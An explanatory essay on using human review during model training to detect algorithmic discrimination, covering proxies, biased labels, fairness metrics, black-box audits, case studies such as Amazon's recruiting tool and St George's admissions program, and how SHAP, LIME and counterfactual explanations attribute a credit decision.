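# Involving people in model training to detect discrimination, and the black-box problem

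## How a model learns to discriminate, and where people can step in

In human-in-the-loop training, people judge a machine learning model's behaviour or reasons, and their judgements change what it learns next. Researchers have proposed it, among other uses, as a remedy for algorithmic discrimination. A model that scores loan applicants, job candidates or defendants can learn to treat some groups worse than others even though nobody told it to. Many such models are also black boxes. Anyone with access can see the inputs and outputs, but nobody can follow how the model gets from one to the other, so a lender may use a biased model for years without knowing it. Under the proposal, people inspect what the model is learning during training and have it corrected before it is used for real decisions.

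*FairCaipi* (Heidrich, Slany and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with an invented bank. A woman studying for a master's degree in biology applies for a property loan. The model rejects her, and the accompanying explanation gives her sex as the reason. The bank's expert agrees with the refusal, since the applicant has no job and too little capital of her own, but objects to the reason, so the expert adds counterexamples to the training data and retrains the model. *FAIRPLAI* (2025), a later framework of the same kind, gives people more controls. Decision-makers see how accuracy, privacy and group outcomes trade off, choose the fairness criterion themselves, and review explanations and borderline cases.

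The case for all such schemes rests on four premises:

1. Models learn discrimination that nobody wrote in.
2. Their opacity hides it.
3. People who get a suitable view of the model recognise it.
4. Developers can turn that recognition into a change that removes the discrimination without causing another.

The proposal needs the first premise because otherwise there would be nothing to look for, and the second because otherwise an ordinary statistical test would be enough and nobody would need to look inside the model. The third and fourth concern people's role, and one can be true without the other, because a person may see a problem clearly but have no way to fix it. The first premise is well supported, though some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

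### What training does

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses the common example of a spam filter to show how a model learns. People first sort old e-mails into spam and non-spam, which gives each message a label. A message's features are its measurable properties, such as the phrases in it or the address it came from. A program then searches for correlations between features and labels, and the set of correlations it finds is the model.

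A simple model for credit might work with a weighted sum,

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × savings + w₃ × years in current job + …

and approve everyone above a cut-off. Training, or fitting, means adjusting the weights w until the scores match the records of past borrowers as closely as possible. No one picks the weights by hand. Larger models have vastly more of them and no formula that fits on a line, but they too adjust their weights to reduce error. Developers keep back part of the records as test data and check how well the finished model predicts cases it has not met.

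*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two programs that people often treat as one. Programmers write the "trainer", which uses data and a goal to build the "screener", a rule that gives each applicant a score. Someone who searches the trainer's code for prejudice will usually find none, because the code is written to reduce errors and need not mention women or men. People still shape the screener by choosing which past cases to include, which features to record and what counts as success.

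Test data offer limited protection against discrimination. They normally come from the same records as the training data, so a model that has learned a prejudice from the labels scores well for reproducing it.

### Three ways in

A model learns to discriminate most directly from past decisions. In the 1980s, a British medical school with too many applicants built a program to sort them and trained it on admission files from earlier years. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff who made the earlier selections had too.

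A label can lead to discrimination even when no prejudiced person assigned it. An employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late will mark down people who live far from work. If immigrants live further out on average, this definition puts them at a disadvantage however well they do the job. The problem is harder in criminal justice. COMPAS is an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, and researchers use a data set about it to test their own models. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, notes that the labels in this data set record re-arrest rather than re-offending, and that arrests depend on where the police patrol. A model with equal error rates against those labels may therefore still be unfair to defendants.

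Unequal data are a second way a model can learn to discriminate. If the police stop more people from one ethnic group, that group appears more often in the crime records. When police use a model trained on those records to decide where to patrol, they send more officers to the same streets and record more crime there. Data can also include too little about a group. Boston used Street Bump, a smartphone app that reports potholes as volunteers drive over them. Poorer people own fewer smartphones, so the app risked missing potholes on their roads. Boston knew about the problem and tried to correct for it. A model trained on few examples of a group will mostly fit the patterns of everyone else.

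Thin data on minorities is probably the best-known explanation of unfair models, and possibly an overrated one. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, took seven data sets, damaged the training part on purpose and left the test part alone. They could vary three quantities:

- the underrepresentation factor u, the share of the disadvantaged group that they deleted from training, up to the whole group;
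- the flip factor f, the share of the group's favourable labels that they switched to unfavourable ones;
- the proxy factor, a measure of how well the remaining features predict who belongs to the group.

Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than the literature had assumed, while label bias combined with proxies could be far more harmful. However, the test sets are free only of the bias that Ceccon and colleagues added, not of bias in the original data. COMPAS, one of the seven datasets, already had biased labels.

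A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on the basis of which the law forbids worse treatment. A proxy is a permitted input that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the standard example of a bank whose model never receives anyone's ethnic origin but learns that people in one postcode tend to default. If the postcode correlates with ethnic origin, refusing loans there harms an ethnic group. Deleting the protected attribute, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, still lets the model use the postcode.

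Proxies and bad labels do more harm together than separately. If the training data includes 1,000 creditworthy women and the flip factor is 0.2, 200 of them are labeled as bad risks. When no feature separates women from men, the resulting error can't fall on women specifically, so it is spread thinly over everyone with similar finances. When a feature reveals sex, marking down people with that feature brings the model's predictions closer to the false labels, so training pushes the weights in that direction. Nobody asked for this change, but it counts as an improvement because the trainer's only standard is how well the predictions match the labels.

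Checking variables one at a time will miss some proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a methods paper on finding proxies, uses an existing distinction between simple proxies, where one feature is linked to the protected attribute, and complex ones, where several features are linked to it together. Institutions often sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists. This works for simple proxies, but a complex proxy could consist entirely of variables from the green list.

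*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) used 30,000 Taiwanese credit card records to train models to predict default in twelve configurations. It then trained a second set of models to predict each person's sex from the other inputs. These reached an AUC of up to 0.65, and a model with that score ranks a randomly chosen man and woman correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Age and marital status were the most useful inputs for predicting sex, but credit limit and recent bills also helped.

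So sex can still be partly guessed from the other inputs after it is deleted. This gives a model the means to discriminate, but it takes a further test to show that the model used them. Navya and colleagues conclude that the default models discriminate in a way standard audits miss, but their evidence doesn't show this. All twelve models passed the usual fairness measures, with differences between the sexes often near zero. The paper also finds that age and marital status weigh differently in predictions for men and for women, but this could simply reflect that the men and women in the data differ in age and marital status.

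Deleting race from the data can make discrimination worse. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that relies on recommendation letters from teachers who write weaker ones for students of one race. Only a model with access to race can detect that those students do better in college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it.

### What counts as discrimination, and how to measure a gap

The law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the European Union's directive on equal treatment of men and women at work (available on EUR-Lex), direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of their sex than someone else in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The rough American equivalents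 are disparate treatment and disparate impact. A model that receives an applicant's sex and lowers the score for women discriminates directly. The postcode model seems to discriminate indirectly, although *Now You See Me Now You Don't* notes that one can argue for disparate treatment when neutral features carry the same information as the protected attribute.

Because of the justification clause, a gap between groups raises the legal question but doesn't settle it. Statistics can still show how large the gap is and what kind it is. A standard dataset for practising this is the German Credit data, which covers a thousand loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The label records whether the borrower kept to the contract. Heidrich and colleagues count 499 good risks among 690 men (72.3 per cent) and 201 among 310 women (64.8 per cent), a difference of 7.5 percentage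 points.

That figure describes the labels. Measuring a model also requires its predictions, so suppose a hypothetical model approves 549 of the men and 211 of the women. Here "positive" means the model predicts a good risk.

| | Recorded as men | Recorded as women | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good risks in the data | 499 of 690 (72.3%) | 201 of 310 (64.8%) | 7.5 |
| Approved by the model | 549 of 690 (79.6%) | 211 of 310 (68.1%) | 11.5 |
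| True positive rate: good risks approved | 459 of 499 (92.0%) | 171 of 201 (85.1%) | 6.9 |
| False positive rate: bad risks approved | 90 of 191 (47.1%) | 40 of 109 (36.7%) | 10.4 |
| False discovery rate: bad risks among those approved | 90 of 549 (16.4%) | 40 of 211 (19.0%) | −2.6 |

The 11.5-point gap in approvals is the statistical parity difference, which is the difference between two groups in the share who get a given outcome. It can be calculated without knowing who actually repaid, unlike the other measures. The true positive rate, the share of applicants who would repay that the model approves, is lower for women, who have a 14.9 per cent chance of refusal even if they would repay, against 8.0 per cent for such men. A lender could reply that the false discovery rate, the share of approved applicants who defaulted, was slightly higher for women. Both figures are correct, and a model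 can rarely equalise every measure at once when groups differ in their underlying rates.

The meaning of "false positive" also depends on the setting. In credit, it is a bad payer who gets a loan, which is a mistake in the applicant's favour. When a model flags people for a fraud inquiry, the flag is the positive outcome, so a false positive is someone wrongly put under suspicion.

The original 7.5-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. But it is a gap in recorded repayment and does not by itself prove that anyone discriminated. Kleinberg and colleagues treat this as a problem of attribution, since a disparity may come from the scoring rule, the chosen goal, the available inputs, or real differences in circumstances that arose long before anyone applied. A smaller gap would not have ruled out discrimination by the bank either, because the data cover only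 people who got a loan. If the bank had set a higher bar for women, the women it accepted would tend to repay better, and the discrimination would have narrowed the gap in the labels.

The size of the gap is also partly an artefact of sampling. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, bad loans are heavily over-represented in the sample. If they were sampled at, say, six times the rate of good ones, correcting for this would raise the shares of good risks in the two groups to 94.0 and 91.7 per cent and reduce the gap to 2.3 points.

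A more serious problem is that the two groups don't separate men from women, because the original documentation had the wrong code table. The code it gave for divorced, separated and married women also covers single men, so the "310 women" include an unknown number of men. The corrected categories in R Documentation's *creditdata* have a separate entry for single women, whom the usual count places among the "690 men". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found 35 articles that use German Credit, which makes it the third most popular data set in the survey, and many researchers kept extracting sex from the faulty column for years after the correction. The arithmetic above is correct, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how German women repaid their loans in 1974. Results on "gender bias" from these data, including those of Heidrich and colleagues, have the same problem.

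### Where a person can act

People can intervene when they choose the data and labels, while the model trains, in an audit before release, and when the model makes an individual decision. *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (2025) describes work on human-in-the-loop fairness as ranging from data labelling to model evaluation, and adds that most such systems require either expertise or a lot of effort from the people involved.

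The choice of data and labels comes first and constrains every later step. If a model predicts arrests when the question was about crime, no later correction will fix it. But it is hard to know which early choice caused a harm. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports a classroom exercise with 37 students, all of whom had already taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices lead to harm, teams had half an hour to explain a harm in a field of their choice and propose a remedy. The teams struggled to do this. One said a child welfare tool harmed Black communities because it had only three racial categories, which does not explain how the harm came about. Others blamed "biased data" and asked for more data. The exercise was short and the participants were students, but Black and colleagues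 say the result fits their experience with practitioners.

Audits allow more time but can still come too late. In 2020 the American lender Upstart agreed with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model, which used information such as the name of an applicant's college. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then tested different combinations of features to find a less discriminatory model, and found one that performed less well. Black and colleagues note that Upstart had by then updated the model under investigation.

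The term "human in the loop" often covers both correcting a model during training and reviewing its individual decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to this usage. Training involves a real loop because a person's feedback goes back into the model and changes its later output. When an official approves or overrides a finished model's recommendation, that decision need not feed back into the model. However, Wilson and colleagues consider systems with training loops far from being used in consequential settings, and they point out that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. A person who corrects labels to make a model more accurate is not necessarily checking it for discrimination.

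The invented credit model wrongly refuses 40 creditworthy men and 30 creditworthy women. A reviewer who reads every refused file at the decision stage and spots every mistake will still find more wronged men than women. The women's higher error rate appears only after dividing by the size of each group. At the men's error rate, 16 women would be wrongly refused, so about 14 of the 30 refusals are excess, but no single file shows whether it is one of the 14. In a legal context, *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) likewise notes that discrimination that is hard to detect in an individual case becomes easier to see across a whole population.

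When a reviewer overrides a model's refusal, only that applicant benefits. The weights don't change, so the next woman with the same features gets the same score. A correction during training changes the weights, so it affects every later applicant, including people the reviewer never had in mind. This makes early intervention attractive, but a reviewer who misreads the pattern during training spreads the mistake just as widely.

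## The black-box problem and what it hides

The second premise, that a model's opacity hides its discrimination, is only partly true. An auditor with the right records can usually show that a model refuses more women than men without examining its weights. Opacity mostly hides the reason for the gap, and therefore what to fix. How much it hides depends on why the model is opaque.

### Where opacity comes from

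A model is opaque to people who cannot find out how it reached its output. Often they don't know all the inputs either. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that people who can't tell why a system turned them down can hardly judge whether their ethnic origin had anything to do with it.

Jenna Burrell's paper *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity, and later writers still use the list:

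- secrecy, when a company or government withholds how its model works;
- lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code;
- complexity, when nobody can follow the model's calculation, including its developers.

A person can follow a weighted sum of three inputs, but a neural network sends its inputs through a series of layers, each of which mixes the results of the one before. Its developers can print out every weight and still not know why it refused a particular applicant. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this a cognitive mismatch, because the model optimises over far more dimensions than a person can reason about.

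A model can be secret without being complex. COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, seems to be an example. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin writes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it.

The remedies also differ by cause. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests education and independent expert advice to address lack of skill, and more readable models to address complexity. It expects secrecy to be hard to remove because companies and governments benefit from it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that built-in explanations could help with both lack of skill and complexity.

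Human review during training does most to overcome a lack of technical skill. A loan officer who cannot program can still judge whether an applicant's sex is an acceptable reason for refusal, provided someone puts the reason into words. Review doesn't end secrecy, because the reviewers work for the developer and rejected applicants learn only what the company tells them. It also doesn't make a complex model simpler. The reviewer sees an explanation, usually calculated by another program, and may correct the wrong thing if that explanation is wrong.

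### St George's and Amazon

Most of the people who relied on the admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London could not see how it worked, although anyone able to read code could have understood it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing it in the 1970s. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules to imitate them. By 1979, after some adjustment, the program's decisions matched the selection panel's in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Because Franglen wrote the rules himself, the program was not a trained model in the modern sense, although Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the old admission files as its training data. From 1982 it did all the initial screening, a stage at which the school rejected about three-quarters of applicants.

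The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name alone, and women lost three points on average. Some staff noticed during an internal review that names and birthplaces affected the score, but Franglen assured them that the effect was marginal. In December 1986 two senior lecturers went to the Commission for Racial Equality, which opened an inquiry. It found that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin. The commission published its report in February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, as Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament, confirms.

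The commission could prove its case by reading the program, and staff at St George's could have done the same years earlier. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A Blot on the Profession*, report that many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did failed to report the bias. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which extends Burrell's approach to institutions, describes a similar gap between specialist knowledge and an institution's capacity to review.

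Amazon's experimental recruiting tool was a harder case, because its builders could not be sure what it had learned. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. Most of the CVs came from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system did not rate candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

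Amazon edited the models so that these terms no longer counted. According to Dastin's sources, this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", and nobody would think to list "executed" as a word that reveals sex. If each of the 500 models had one weight per term, the team would have had 25 million weights to check. Checking them all would still have missed proxies made up of several harmless-looking words.

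Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. People often cite the tool as a project that failed because of bias, but Dastin's sources said it also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. The report establishes that Amazon could not rule out discrimination by the edited models, but not that they still discriminated. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

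### Testing a model without opening it

Amazon's team could not list every proxy, but it could have compared the scores of similarly qualified men and women after each edit. This is a serious objection to the second premise. Discrimination often shows up in a model's outputs, and a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, can detect it there no matter how complex the model is.

One kind of black-box test compares outcomes between groups. Let A be the protected attribute, Y what actually happened (1 if the borrower repaid) and Ŷ the model's prediction. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose a condition they call equalised odds:

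P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. The invented credit model fails both conditions because both rates are lower for women than for men. Hardt and colleagues prefer these conditions to equal approval rates because a perfectly accurate model always satisfies them, but would fail to give equal approval rates wherever repayment differs between groups.

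The auditor needs to know only each applicant's group, the model's decision and the true outcome, but the outcome is often missing for applicants the lender refused.

A paired test instead changes one attribute and keeps everything else the same. Researchers have long used versions of it on human employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites the largest such study in the United States, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. The economists found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of positions. Tests on a model can be cleaner, because the tester can submit the same file twice with only the name changed. Researchers now automate such tests for language models.

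Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can be easier to question than people. They concede that nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its code. But an investigator can run the model as often as necessary, change one feature at a time, and look up which data and which goal the developers chose. A manager who rejected a candidate may lie about the reasons, or may not know them, because people often construct their reasons afterwards. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* adds that examining human decision-makers in detail almost certainly costs more than examining a model.

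The St George's case supports this view. The program largely reproduced the human panel's choices, so the same bias was presumably there before 1979. It became provable once Franglen turned it into numerical rules.

However, the argument depends on access to the model's components. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to store the training data and every other component of a model, and to let others examine them. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. A job applicant who suspects a hiring tool of discrimination has no such access and can only apply and wait for the result.

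### What black-box tests need

An auditor needs to know people's race to test a model for racial discrimination. The application form did not record origin, so nobody could say what share of non-European applicants St George's or Westminster Medical School accepted. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster, which made St George's look good. Fortunately, the inquiry could rely on the code instead. The commission recommended that the form record applicants' origin. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that minorities had to be identified on the form to protect them.

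European law makes collecting such data difficult. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health and several other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so tests for sex discrimination face fewer obstacles. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, makes an exception for bias testing. It allows the provider of a high-risk system to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must also restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Bommasani and colleagues expect hiring tools like those they studied to count as high-risk.

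The 2024 wording of the exception covers the company that provides the system, but not an employer who only uses it or an outside group that wants to check it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other systems and to the organisations that use them, so the 2024 wording may no longer be in force.

Even with complete data, an auditor who groups people wrongly can miss discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues obtained four years of records from pymetrics, a company that sells hiring algorithms. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database by how they play. The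 model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications are not recommended, and a recruiter will probably never look at them.

American regulators judge such results by the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant counts as adverse impact. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so the company passes. Its researchers had earlier reported similar results.

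American guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did so, they found the following:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact, among those tested | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations there at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

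The 10.6 per cent figure is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, the count would be 136.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the masking with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each. The tool recommends 80 Black and 70 white applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for finance. The ratio in finance is 0.6, far below the limit, but when the two jobs are pooled, the rates are 55 per cent for Black applicants and 60 per cent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.92. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and Bommasani and colleagues interpret the official guidance to mean that auditors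 should pool a vendor's data in this way.

The games contain no overt demographic information, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model, so the gaps must have come from differences in how groups play. But the study is also a black-box test, because the researchers measured adverse impact using only the recommendations and recorded race. It supports both the objection and the reply to it, since a better black-box test found a problem that another had missed.

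In the study by Bommasani and colleagues, about 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race, and fewer than half of the positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. The study also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, and adverse impact alone does not prove that an employer broke the law.

In a paired test, the tester needs a hypothesis about what to change. Swapping the name on a CV would not have revealed that Amazon's model favoured the word "executed". The pymetrics models have no race field to change, and nobody knows how to play their games the way a member of another group would.

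Random variation in scores also makes discrimination harder to detect. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) describes a test of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Investigators set up ten identical job listings and applied to each with an identical CV. Both platforms gave the same CV different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. The investigation did not test for discrimination, but when scores vary this way, comparing a single pair of CVs that differ only in the name cannot establish it. A tester has to repeat the comparison until the average difference can be distinguished from random variation.

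### From the gap to its cause

Hardt and colleagues use two invented situations to prove that outcome comparisons have a deeper limit. In the first, group membership itself helps to predict repayment. The most accurate score adds points for belonging to the favoured group, or for a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, so it looks like profiling. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the most accurate score is wealth alone.

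Hardt and colleagues then choose the numbers so that group, score and repayment have the same joint distribution in both cases. In both, 88 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of the other repay. Any test that uses only these three quantities must therefore produce the same result for the profiling score and the wealth score.

A paired test could distinguish the profiling score from the wealth score if the profiling score used group membership directly. If it used language at home instead, the tester would have to think of changing the language. Reading the formula might not help either, because the wealth score in this construction equals the sum of the two features behind the profiling score. An observer has to know what the features mean and how they relate to repayment. This is a reason to involve people, but they need to understand lending at least as much as they need to see inside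 the model.

The dispute over COMPAS shows how easily people confuse a racial gap in scores with its cause. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. Race helped to predict the scores even after allowing for age and criminal history, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so race may have made up for errors in the linear model. COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Black defendants could still be worse off under it, but that would be indirect discrimination, which calls for a different remedy.

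Developers can sometimes fix a gap without knowing its cause. Hardt and colleagues adjust the model's decisions afterwards, using only its output and the applicant's group. In the credit example, 99 women were refused, and approving 46 of them at random would raise the women's true positive rate to the men's. About 14 of the 46 would repay and 32 would not. A lender that has the underlying scores can do better by lowering the cut-off for women, because the extra approvals then go to the refused applicants with the highest scores.

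But a lower cut-off for women treats applicants differently because of their sex, which may itself be unlawful. It also leaves the cause in place. A gap caused by prejudiced labels calls for new labels, and one caused by a proxy may call for different inputs. Bommasani and colleagues could not say whether pymetrics could have built less discriminatory models that served employers equally well, because they could not see how the company developed its models. Human review during training could help because reviewers can see the data, the goal and the model's reasons together.

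### Models that people can read

Rudin would avoid much of this difficulty by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions when a readable model does as well. One method, called CORELS, searches for a short list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one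 mistake.

A reviewer can see within a minute that this model treats young men differently from young women, but other problems are harder to see. The rule about more than three prior offences looks neutral, but Rudin notes that criminal history correlates with race in such data. To find out how much worse the rule is for Black defendants, the reviewer has to compare outcomes across racial groups. A readable model can also fail, as Amsterdam's welfare model did.

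Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes, ages and past offences. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Because the team could read the results, they found errors in the data and in their assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin suggests that companies prefer black boxes partly because nobody would pay much for three rules that fit on a card. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well.

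The argument for complex models is that they are sometimes more accurate, and the dispute is mostly about how often. *The Tyranny of Data?* accepts that a readable model might perform worse. Rudin herself grants that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, though she thinks developers can make those models somewhat readable without losing accuracy. In 2018 she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but her experience was mainly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables.

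Her argument is strong for credit scoring and for predicting reoffending, and a lender with twenty named inputs should have to show why it needs anything more complicated. It is weaker for hiring tools that read free text. Talenteria, for instance, says it uses ChatGPT for initial screening, and a short list of rules cannot read a CV the way ChatGPT does. The pymetrics models pose another problem, because their inputs are detailed measurements of game play, and a reviewer could read a rule about those inputs without knowing what they measure. An employer that wants to keep such a system and have people check the reasons for its decisions must rely on explanations that another program produces.

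## Explanations of single decisions as a way to see discrimination

The third premise is that people recognise discrimination once they have a suitable view of the model. Reviewers usually get an explanation of one decision at a time, like the one in Heidrich and colleagues' example of an invented bank, where an applicant's sex had counted against her. User studies suggest that such explanations help people notice when a model uses a protected attribute directly. They help much less when it uses a proxy instead, and people who notice a problem don't reliably make better decisions.

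### How an attribution divides up a score

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. SHAP treats the features as the partners and divides the difference between one applicant's score and the average score among them.

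Suppose a lender uses this model:

score = 40 + 20 × high income + 20 × savings − 12 × woman − 16 × woman without savings

Each term counts as 1 if it is true of the applicant and 0 if it isn't, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 50. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have savings and half are women, and the three are unrelated. The average score is then 50. A woman with a high income and no savings scores 40 + 20 − 12 − 16 = 32, so the lender refuses her. A man with the same finances scores 60 and gets the loan.

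Shapley values are calculated by revealing the applicant's features one at a time and recording how the expected score changes. Before any are revealed, the expected score is the average of 50. Her high income raises it to 60, her lack of savings lowers it to 46, and her sex lowers it by 14 points to 32. If her sex is revealed before her savings, it lowers the expected score by only 10 points, because part of the extra penalty for women without savings is then attributed to savings. The Shapley value of each feature is its average effect over every possible order.

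| Order in which the features become known | Income | Savings | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, sex | +10 | −14 | −14 |
| Income, sex, savings | +10 | −18 | −10 |
| Savings, income, sex | +10 | −14 | −14 |
| Savings, sex, income | +10 | −14 | −14 |
| Sex, income, savings | +10 | −18 | −10 |
| Sex, savings, income | +10 | −18 | −10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +10 | −16 | −12 |

The three values add up to −18, which is exactly the distance from the average of 50 to her score of 32. For a feature i in a set N of n features, the general formula is

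φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change when i becomes known too. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features there are four such sets for each feature. With twenty there are more than half a million, so for larger models SHAP usually estimates the values.

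A reviewer who sees "sex: −12" knows that the model uses sex, but could easily underestimate the effect. The applicant would have scored 28 points more as a man. The Shapley value is smaller because it compares her with the average of all applicants, half of whom are women. The man with the same finances gets +10 for income, −12 for savings and +12 for sex. His value for sex is 24 points higher than hers, and the other 4 points of the difference are under savings, where a reviewer is unlikely to look for an effect of sex.

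### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, describes how a model behaves on cases similar to a given one. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these scores, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. In the example, being a woman lowers the score by 28 points among people without savings and by 12 among people with savings. LIME would therefore give sex a weight between the two, closer to 28 because this applicant has no savings.

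A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The refused applicant has two, since she would have scored 60 if she were a man and 68 if she had savings. Both are true, but a reviewer who sees only the explanation about savings has no reason to suspect that sex mattered. The explanation about sex is in effect a paired test on a single file.

Explanations of the same refusal can give a figure of −12, a figure near −28, or the statement that a man would have got the loan. SHAP measures how far each feature moved her result from the average, LIME measures which features matter for people like her, and the counterfactual gives one change that would have led to a different decision. Reviewers who don't know what each tool shows may think that two tools disagree when both are right.

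### When the model never sees sex

Sex can appear in all these explanations because the model receives it. A lender would normally leave it out, since the law forbids using it. Suppose the lender deletes sex and retrains, and the new model subtracts 20 points for a gap in employment. If 60 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men have such a gap, women lose 12 points on average and men lose 2. The explanation for a woman with a gap no longer lists sex. It shows "gap in employment: −13", because she loses 20 points and the average applicant loses 7. A lender might reasonably care about a gap in employment, and perhaps it does help predict repayment. But the reviewer can't tell from the −13 how much of the penalty is justified by that and how much comes from prejudice in the old records.

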